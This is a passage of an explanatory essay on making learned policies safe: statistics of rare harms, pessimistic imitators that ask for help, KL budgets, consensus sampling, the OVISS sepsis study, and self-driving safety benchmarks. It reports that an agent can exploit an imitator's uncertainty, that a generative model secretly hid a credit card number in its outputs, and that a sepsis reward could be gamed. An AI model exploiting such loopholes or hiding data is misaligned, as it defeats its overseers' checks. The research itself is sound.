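For rare harms, even a very long record may be too short. If the chance of a collision on each fast passage is p, the chance of seeing none in n passages is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

p ≈ (ln 20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 1 million fast passages without a collision, the risk of a collision could still be as high as 3 in a million per passage. If a collision costs $1,000,000, the expected loss could be $3 per passage, compared with $0.04 for slowing. The Hand formula stops requiring the truck to slow when the risk falls to 1 in 25 million, and a company would need 75 million fast passages without a collision to show that the risk is that low. Experts go fast once in 1,000 passages, so a record of their driving would have to cover 75 billion passages. A large fleet that always went fast could collect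 75 million in under a year, but if the risk were high, the company would find out by injuring people.

The $3 is only an upper limit, and the true loss is zero if a locked gate keeps everyone out, which someone can check.

Pessimism cannot make up for the missing collisions if the reward measures only time. Suppose a fast passage saves 4 cents on average, and the saving typically varies by 2 cents. After 100 fast passages, the average is uncertain by about 0.2 cents. Subtracting twice that uncertainty still leaves a saving of 3.6 cents, which favours going fast.

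Adding collisions to the reward may not help either. If engineers estimate uncertainty from how much the recorded rewards vary, the answer is still 3.6 cents, because the record contains no collision. The proofs behind CQL and SPIBB instead use the largest possible reward or loss, which is far too cautious here. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit of this kind, would still leave a possible loss of about $1,200 per passage after a million fast passages without a collision, and the truck would need almost a quadrillion such passages before it could save its four cents. The 3/n rule gives a much tighter limit because it uses the number of collisions directly, but engineers can apply it only to a harm they have thought of and know how to count.

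An action can be rare in the data and still be safe. For example, a new sensor might let a truck stop whenever someone approaches the corner from the far side. If the experts had no such sensor, the record contains few of these stops, and a pessimistic method may rate them poorly even though they make the truck safer.

The recorded fast passages may also be unusually safe, because experts may go fast only when they can see that the next aisle is empty. If the record omits what they saw, going fast looks safe in general, and a policy that always goes fast will sometimes do so when someone is there. The 3/n rule does not account for this, because it assumes that future fast passages will be like the recorded ones.

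### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

The same problem arises in medicine, because doctors choose treatments for reasons the records may omit. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It learned from intensive care records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to its recommendations.

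Critics replied that doctors might have given other doses because a patient was unusually ill, in which case the dose did not explain the death. They added that few recorded treatments follow a new policy from beginning to end. If a policy agrees with doctors in 90% of hours, and each hour is independent, only about 0.6% of 48-hour treatments match it throughout. An evaluation based on those treatments may include very few patients.

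A later and much larger study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning to find a rule for a narrower decision, when to start vasopressin. Septic shock is a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually treat it with norepinephrine first and may then add vasopressin, but guidelines leave the timing open. The study trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then tested it on records of 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere.

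In the other hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The rule would also have started it earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors. Over all patients, the density ratio for starting vasopressin is only 2.8, but it could be much higher for patients with mild shock, whom doctors rarely treated this way.

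Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which the doctor's decision matched the rule with hours in which it did not. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, they found that the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the decisions matched (95% confidence interval 9% to 27% lower). They also estimated the reward patients would have received under the rule, by giving more weight to recorded treatments that resembled it. The estimate favoured the rule in the hospitals elsewhere, but in the held-out patients from the California hospitals, the interval was too wide to show a difference.

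Several checks supported the result. For example, matching the rule did not predict whether deaths fell in odd-numbered or even-numbered hours, which it should not affect. But the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave later rewards slightly less weight, used two-hour steps instead of one-hour ones, or weighted the parts of the reward equally. Of the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctor chose vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour the rule recommended.

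The analysis could adjust only for recorded factors, and the records did not show the source of a patient's infection or how soon doctors had dealt with it. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it made both matching the rule and dying about 46% more likely. In *ABC'S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) consider this only moderate protection against such factors, because the study also lacked data on antibiotics and other vasopressors. Randomised trials of drugs like vasopressin had found about 5% lower mortality, with a margin of error that included no benefit, so a much larger effect called for caution.

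Murray and colleagues also criticise the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 point for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Over many hours, the small rewards could add up to outweigh a death, so the policy might learn to reduce the dose even where this did not help the patient survive. They would test the rule again with a reward in which nothing could outweigh a death. The study also compared the rule with three simple ones, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest, so they are weak comparisons.

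A count threshold would not have prevented these problems. Doctors had given vasopressin to 908 of the 3,608 patients in the training data, far more than the thresholds in SPIBB's experiments, but that count doesn't show why they chose those patients.

Even a flawless analysis of old records could not show what would happen if doctors used the rule. They might ignore it, follow it too readily or change other treatments in response. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah warns against concluding that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

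A randomised trial can test whether earlier vasopressin helps, although it may not test this particular rule. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review that takes account of OVISS, still describes the best timing as uncertain. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternates between advising doctors to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is low and advising them to wait until it is four times as high. The researchers will compare deaths within 28 days. The hospital's current strategy determines each patient's group, so a doctor's private judgement of how ill the patient is cannot affect it.

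## What should a policy do where the demonstrations give no guidance?

Suppose a pipe bursts and floods the aisle that leads to the blind corner. None of the recorded passages has water on the floor. The base policy still gives a probability for every speed, but here those probabilities are weak evidence of what the experts would do. A quantilizer or a KL budget would keep the truck close to the base policy's guess. The truck could follow that guess, pursue its proxy reward, take some action that is safe by default, or ask a person.

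### Guessing, optimising and stopping

Mistakes can compound, even if a guess is good enough for one small surprise. *DISEIL* (2026), a paper on robot learning, explains that a small mistake takes the learner into a state it has never seen, where it makes more mistakes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) reviews an earlier result that a clone's total error over T decisions can reach T² × ε if it errs with probability ε per decision in situations the experts encounter. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and T at 100, the total can reach 1, compared with 0.01 if no mistake led to another.

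Optimising is worse when errors are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which without trying one. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees try everything and make up for their errors later, but a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

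A default action avoids both problems if designers can find one that is safe. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) trained a driving policy that may choose an action only if a fallback manoeuvre would still be safe afterwards, whatever the other drivers did. They showed that imitation error grows only in proportion to T if the policy is trained with this restriction, but can grow with T² if engineers add it afterwards. Stopping is the obvious default for the truck, but a stopped truck may block a fire exit and delivers nothing until someone comes.

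### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that acts when it is confident about what the demonstrator might do and otherwise asks. It works as follows:

1. Start with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, and give each a weight.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
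3. Rank the models by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model above it, where α is a small number.
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it.
5. Choose an action with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models fit the dry-floor recordings equally well, so each has a weight of 1/2, but they make different predictions about water. The table compares this pessimistic imitator with an ordinary one that averages the models.

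| Action on a wet floor | Model A | Model B | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Creep forward | 39% | 20% | 29.5% | 20% |
| Full speed | 1% | 50% | 25.5% | 1% |
| Ask | – | – | – | 49% |

Each time the truck queries the expert and the expert stops, model B's weight halves relative to model A's. With α at 0.001, ten such responses eliminate model B. The truck then follows model A and no longer queries the expert about wet floors.

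With a larger α, the truck would ask fewer questions but could discard the correct model. If model A is correct but the expert's first answer happens to be one of the rare fast passages, model A's weight falls to about 2%. With α at 0.05, the truck would then discard model A, go fast half the time and never ask again. With α at 0.001, it would keep both models and continue asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. For α = 0.001, this lower bound is 99.8%.

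### A stricter KL budget

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator as the base policy for an agent that pursues reward. As long as the true model is on the list, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering a base policy's probabilities never reduces another policy's KL divergence from it, so any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator.

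For a truck that always takes the wet floor at full speed, the divergence from the averaged imitator is ln(1/0.255), or 1.4 nats. From the pessimistic imitator it is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the same as from model A. A budget of 2 nats would allow this behaviour if the base policy were the averaged imitator, but forbid it if the base policy were the pessimistic one. Cohen and colleagues describe the switch to a pessimistic imitator as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It closes the loophole they found in ordinary imitators, whose uncertainty about new situations an agent can exploit.

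A budget can also become impossible to meet if the policy must always act. In the example, the closest such policy diverges by ln(1/0.51), or 0.67 nats. If the models had no action in common, every such policy would diverge infinitely. Cohen and colleagues would therefore let the agent refuse to act and, ideally, ask for help instead.

The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be on the list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. No one can run the imitator with a list broad enough to make this likely. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a modest collection of trained networks might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where an error could be catastrophic, because every network might miss the same possibility. They have not tested the proposal in experiments. An agent kept this close to people may also lose some of the benefit of exceeding human ability.

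### How many questions?

An imitator that always asked would copy the demonstrator perfectly and save no work. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero. If the probabilities of asking at each step are cubed and added up over all time, the expected total is at most

number of actions × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The agent may never stop asking, but it will ask more and more rarely. For example, if the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. The bound guarantees little in practice. For the flooded aisle it is 180 billion, so the truck could ask on each of its first 180 billion passages without exceeding it.

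Another theorem states that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. It too is weak at realistic numbers, because with the truck's values it limits an event's probability under the imitator only if the event is rarer than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ under the demonstrator. The KL result has no such large constants.

In a simulated example, the imitator did far better than its bounds guaranteed. A travel agent chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent, which by design included the true one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent about 487 times per run, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a restaurant, and no client quit.

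A pessimistic agent need not be a pure imitator. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an earlier agent that pursues reward but defers to a mentor. Its performance approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks the mentor for help less and less often. The argument that it would greatly outperform some mentors is informal, except for a proof in a toy case.

### Practical versions

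*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the practical method closest to the pessimistic imitator. The method draws a candidate from one of several models at random. It accepts the candidate with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities. After R rejections it abstains. With the two truck models, s = 1 and R = 1, this gives exactly the pessimistic imitator's column in the table. Allowing a second attempt (R = 2) cuts abstention from 49% to 24%, but raises the chance of full speed from 1% to 1.5%. Kalai and colleagues proved that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

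In a test on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures, no image the method returned contained the number. Abstention fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. Separately developed language models may agree too rarely on long texts for the method to produce anything, but agreement should be easier for a truck choosing among a few speeds. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that it sometimes returns one of the best-supported candidates when it would have abstained. A truck on a wet floor would then sometimes act on a guess when the models disagree.

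Plaut and colleagues' agent uses distance instead of a list of models to decide when to ask for help. It asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. If actions that are safe in one situation are nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking both shrink to zero over time, even when some errors are permanent. The number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions with one feature and over 500,000 with ten. The distance must also reflect differences that affect which actions are safe. If the truck's sensors cannot detect water, a flooded aisle looks the same as a dry one, and the water will not prompt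 the truck to ask.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, gave a robot arm two ways to ask for help. A trained policy proposed ten movement sequences, a second model predicted their results, and a vision-language model judged which results matched the instruction. The arm acted if one option stood out, asked a question if several did, and requested a human operator if none did. Yuan and colleagues compared this method with one in which a person watched and stepped in at will, and another that called for help when several copies of the policy disagreed. The table shows the average share of steps in which a person intervened.

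| Task | Yuan and colleagues | Person watching | Copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Disagreement between copies produced many needless requests because there are several good ways to grasp a cup. The pessimistic imitator could have the same trouble, since it responds to differences between actions whether or not they affect safety. Without calibration, the vision-language model was overconfident about ambiguous instructions, and prompting it to reason step by step often made it ask almost every time. Yuan and colleagues calibrated it on 80 labelled cases to include the right options at least 85% of the time. That figure applies to situations like the labelled ones, so it would not cover a first flood. A 15% error rate would also be far too high where people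 could be hurt.

*INSIGHT* (2025), which also studies when robots should request help, found that calibration of this kind was not enough alone. Its most reliable detectors learned from detailed labels showing when help was needed, and designers cannot supply such labels for situations they have not imagined. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods across 19 simulated environments, where agents met unfamiliar tasks and could hand control to an expert they had never worked with. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks.

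When the policy asks for help also matters. *DISEIL* notes that an expert called after a warning may demonstrate only how to recover from a mistake, when the learner needed to see how to avoid the mistake. Its method groups past failures and requests demonstrations that start from chosen situations. For the truck, a supervisor could demonstrate driving down a deliberately wetted aisle before any pipe bursts.

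### Learners, referrals and emergencies

Negligence law makes little allowance for inexperience. A learner driver must meet the standard of a competent, experienced driver. UK Human Rights Blog's *What can reasonably be expected of junior doctors* (2017) acknowledges that this is a bit unfair on learners, but says the alternative would be equally unfair on the people they might injure. By this reasoning, a company could not excuse a collision in a flood by saying that the demonstrations contained no floods.

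Beginners can often meet the standard by asking for help. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor monitoring a premature baby's oxygen put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery. According to PolyU's *Wilsher v Essex AHA 1988*, he asked a senior registrar to check, but the registrar missed the mistake and later repeated it. The Court of Appeal found the registrar negligent but not the junior doctor, because the junior had sought help. The case also shows that asking may not help if the person asked is also wrong. Similarly, the theorems about the pessimistic imitator compare it with the demonstrator, so they give no protection when the demonstrator is wrong.

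Asking for help does not excuse a failure in basic skills. Levy explains in *Wilsher revisited* that a later case, *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital*, set apart taking a history and examining a patient as core skills that doctors at every level need. Noticing water on the floor is a comparable skill for a truck, which cannot ask about a hazard it does not detect.

Experienced professionals may also have to ask for help. California's standard jury instructions, listed in Justia's *Series 500*, include one on a doctor's duty to refer a patient to a specialist. It is often hard to judge how soon to refer. In The National Archives' *Zarb v Odetoyinbo*, a patient with sciatica in both legs argued that this was a strong enough warning of a serious condition to require referral the same day, while the doctor argued that his slower referral was proper.

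Sometimes there is no time to consult anyone. Under the emergency doctrine, courts judge a person by what a reasonable person would do in the same sudden emergency. A driver who swerves to avoid a child may have acted carefully even if a calmer choice would have turned out better. The doctrine generally does not help people who carelessly caused the emergency. English law and Hong Kong law treat sudden illness similarly. CLIC explains that a driver who has an unforeseen attack of low blood sugar may not be negligent, but one who feels unwell and drives on is liable.

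### A truck that can stop and a car that cannot

The rules on beginners and referral suit the truck, because it can wait for an answer. Suppose a supervisor takes two minutes to reply, and the supervisor's time and the truck's waiting are each worth $36 an hour. A question then costs $2.40. If asking would prevent a $1,000,000 collision, the truck must ask under the Hand formula when the chance of that collision is above 2.4 in a million. On a flooded floor near a blind corner, a reasonable person would probably assume the chance is higher than that.

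The total time spent answering depends on how often the trucks send questions. If a fleet makes 100 million passages a year and sends a question on 1 in 10,000, someone must answer 10,000 questions, which takes about 330 hours. At the 4% rate from the restaurant example, answering would take about 133,000 hours, or more than 60 people working full time. There would then be a serious risk of people approving requests out of habit, which Yao warned about.

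A car at 100 km/h travels about 280 metres in ten seconds, so a remote operator who needs ten seconds will usually answer too late. If a mattress falls from a lorry just ahead, the emergency doctrine is the closest legal rule, and a court should ask what a careful driver could have done in the time available. But the doctrine allows for people's inability to think clearly in an instant. A computer can compare many manoeuvres in that time, so a court should make less allowance for haste, though the computer may lack information just as a person would.

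Cohen and colleagues observe that self-driving cars meet unprecedented road conditions all the time, despite enormous datasets. If a car's models start to disagree and it keeps its speed, its developers are in much the same position as a driver who feels unwell and drives on. The developers have even less excuse than the driver, because they had months to choose a general fallback for surprises.

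A car should therefore slow down while it still has room, as a careful driver does in fog. It should also keep a safe fallback available, as Geiger and Straehle's policy does. The fallback has to depend on the road, because braking hard in fast traffic may be more dangerous than continuing to a lay-by. Once the car has stopped somewhere safe, it can, like the truck, ask for help.

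## What if the demonstrators were not careful enough, or more careful than necessary?

A policy that asks its demonstrators for help gets good advice only if they are careful. Drivers often speed, text or roll through stop signs, and some experts take precautions that protect nobody. The technical limits restrict how far a policy may depart from what its demonstrators did, so it can inherit both their carelessness and their needless precautions. Driving provides the best evidence here, because regulators and companies have had to decide which human driver a driverless car should match.

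### A recall over rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to a limited group of drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) system. A new "rolling stop" function let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, without stopping completely. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, the driver had to have the setting switched on, and the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph with good visibility. The car also had to detect no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

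Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function. It knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it, and Insurance Journal (2022) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". But Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, called the function a safety defect. NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022) gives the agency's reason, which is that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

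Plenty of people drive through empty junctions this way, many of them less carefully than Tesla's conditions required. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA mentioned this in the recall documents, so common practice apparently made no difference, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. A simpler explanation is that traffic law requires a full stop whatever other drivers do. Tesla's engineers also designed the function deliberately, so the recall is not evidence that learned policies pick up such habits. A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 cars under pressure from NHTSA, and Fortune (2023) reports that the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included incomplete stops.

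The lack of crashes was weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a rolling stop saves two seconds, worth $0.02, and a collision would cost $1,000,000. The Hand formula then requires a full stop if the risk of a collision is above 1 in 50 million. If all 53,822 cars had made one rolling stop a day since October 2020, they would have made about 25 million. Even with no collisions in those 25 million stops, the risk could be as high as 1 in 8 million. But if a collision at such a low speed cost only $100,000, the threshold would be 1 in 5 million, and the record would be just good enough to justify rolling stops.

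The technical limits would have done little to keep a learned policy from rolling through empty junctions. If the demonstrators roll through half of them, a policy that always does so has a density ratio of 2 and a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could do it every time. Engineers can correct this by deleting the rolling stops from the recordings before training the base policy, or by adding a rule that the car must stop, but both corrections require them to decide what the demonstrators should have done.

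### Building a careful driver

Engineers can build a model of a careful driver and compare the policy with it, instead of correcting recordings one habit at a time. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* introduces such a model, called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. The modelled driver is never sleepy or drunk and always watches the road ahead during a conflict. Waymo acknowledges that no human drives like this all the time.

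NIEON's reaction time starts when another road user does something the driver didn't expect, and it is shorter when evidence of danger builds up quickly. For example, NIEON reacts faster when the car ahead brakes hard than when a situation develops slowly. Waymo fitted the timing to recordings of ordinary driving and added a model of how people brake and swerve.

In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor, the Reference Driver, which it describes as a benchmark for a careful and competent human. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. The model estimates how fast another vehicle is approaching from how quickly its image grows, and it misses growth below a threshold. It then simulates many possible paths for the other vehicle. While these fit its current plan, it keeps driving as before.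 When they do not, surprise accumulates to a set level, and the model then searches for a new plan that avoids a collision without braking, swerving or leaving its lane more than necessary.

In one simulation, two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds apart, and the front car brakes hard. The simulated driver of the rear car takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to change plan. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds more, so the rear car starts to slow after 1.4 seconds.

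Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third without changing the settings. It reproduced human failures as well as successes. When an oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane at a medium angle, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. Evaluating ten times as many plans reduced the model's crash rate to 51.6%.

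That setting therefore greatly affects how strict the benchmark is. The lower value matches human ability, although a court may expect more of a computer. A driverless car could match the Reference Driver in this conflict and still crash four times in five.

### Sixteen fatal collisions, simulated again

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's software with NIEON in reconstructions of real fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona. They put each driver in the position of the road user who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. In 16 simulated conflicts, the results were:

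| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Serious injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions could easily be luck. The injury result is more convincing, because Waymo's software had a lower risk of serious injury than NIEON in every simulated event. However, Waymo published the same percentages in 2022, so the 2026 paper does not measure Waymo's current software.

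Waymo built the benchmark, ran the simulations and reported the comparison, and it has an interest in a benchmark that its product can beat. Outsiders can examine the Reference Driver more easily, because Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology and offers the research code under a non-commercial licence. Waymo is also discussing such models with regulators and the standards body SAE, which could eventually set the benchmark for everyone.

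A larger problem is that these simulations begin once a conflict exists, so they can miss the loss of precautions meant to prevent one, such as slowing at a blind corner. In Waymo's earlier simulations of the Chandler crashes, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another car turn. A policy could lose that habit and still do well in a test of emergency braking. Waymo says the Reference Driver can also model such anticipation, but Schumann and colleagues tested it only on sudden conflicts.

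### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a hypothetical driver as a legal benchmark for safety. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles.

The government's consultation on a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes how hard it was to choose the standard. The Law Commissions, which review the law, had offered three options:

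- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
- as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who replied wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. When a later government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some thought the standard was too low for a machine that never gets tired, and others feared that manufacturers could not meet it.

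The 2026 draft would set the standard at a careful and competent driver and no higher. The government regards this as above average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted, or capable but careless. It rejected a higher standard because nobody had defined one that regulators could measure and extra requirements might delay safer cars. An international regulation with a similar standard should come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

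The draft judges cars mainly by their behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to conditions. In *When Engineering Meets Economics*, Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser suggest that checking behaviour works best for tasks engineers can specify in advance, such as stopping at a sign. They would judge merging into traffic by outcomes, because it is hard to specify but its result is easier to measure.

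The government expects that if cars behave carefully and competently, they will together be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This depends on how much behaviour the examiners see. A vehicle that omits a precaution once in 100 passages has an 82% chance of completing 20 test passages without omitting it. Ministers must also assess the whole fleet's performance every year, which could reveal omissions that a test misses, if someone records them.

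The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver for automated lane-keeping systems. The driver would have to be skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Developers could use the same criterion to choose their demonstrators, which would raise the standard of the base policy before optimisation begins.

The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft as a sensible foundation. A pilot programme for self-driving vehicles had begun in May, according to Future Transport News. By late November, MPs had debated the vehicles' safety. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports a call for technicians who work on self-driving vehicles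 to prove their competence.

### Does "reasonable" mean average or ideal?

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Kevin Tobia (2018) asked different groups of lay people for the average, the ideal and the reasonable amount of various things. The reasonable amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal, so people appear to consider both what others do and what others ought to do when judging what is reasonable.

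In six workshops for the British government's research on driverless cars, members of the public gave moderate support to the "careful and competent driver" as a benchmark. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant a higher standard than the average driver. They also found the phrase ambiguous, and explained it in terms of ways of driving, such as anticipating hazards, rather than accident rates. One participant suggested using the advanced driving test.

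*The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested whether language models can predict such judgements by comparing models with people across several legal settings, using over 10,000 simulated judgements. Some models reproduced patterns in people's answers, such as giving social norms more weight than economic efficiency in negligence cases. A developer could use such a model to check cheaply whether people would object to a policy's driving. But the model would predict opinion, including any mistakes people make about small probabilities, and a court can find a practice negligent even if most people accept it.

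If reasonable care requires more caution than the average driver shows, a policy that copies average drivers has to depart from their behavior to become reasonable. A tight limit on deviation would slow that improvement as much as it would slow the loss of a precaution.

### Fewer crashes than people

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. Excluding motorways, Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles and human drivers about 222 billion.

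Companies had to report even trivial contacts, while people report only about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the company reports and kept only the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, along with doubtful cases. The table gives crashes per million miles. A ratio below 1 means Waymo had the lower crash rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
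|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than the human rate. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The difference in injuries is partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside. The human figures also cover whole urban areas, including places where Waymo did not operate, and judging which incidents people would report is subjective. Still, the difference is large, and earlier studies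 with other methods found similar differences.

The data are much less informative about rare crashes. Human drivers had a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as people would average 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of having none. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes is therefore weak evidence about fatal risk.

A low average crash rate can also hide a dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose Waymo's cars hit cyclists ten times as often as human drivers do, and all their other crash rates stayed the same. Their overall crash rate would rise to about 1.7 per million miles, which is 58% below the human rate. A cyclist hit in a manoeuvre that careful drivers avoid would still have a good argument that the car's conduct was unreasonable. Teoh and colleagues note that federal investigators are examining a crash in which a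 Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The fleet's crash rate elsewhere does not determine whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly there.

Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than people's does not make a car "safe". Their benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it measures how people actually drive rather than how well they could. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting a deadly human record. This is a fair argument for allowing the cars, since replacing an average driver can save lives even if the replacement makes mistakes. But it does not justify a company leaving a cheap precaution out of a car that is already safer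 than average.

### When caution costs other people

A policy can also be too cautious. Schumann and colleagues found that if their model accounted for every path another car could physically take, it would swerve or brake for cars that were just driving in the next lane. They therefore built in the assumption that other drivers follow the rules until there is evidence that they aren't. Human drivers have to make the same assumption, or they could hardly move in traffic.

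Excess caution also uses up other people's time. Suppose a car waits an extra ten seconds at a junction with five cars behind it. If an hour of each car's time is worth $36, the wait costs its own passengers $0.10 but everyone together $0.60. For the wait to be worthwhile under the Hand formula, it must reduce the chance of a $1,000,000 collision by at least 1 in 1.7 million, compared with 1 in 10 million if only the car's own passengers counted. Wright's objection to counting a company's own savings has less force here, because most of this cost falls on the public.

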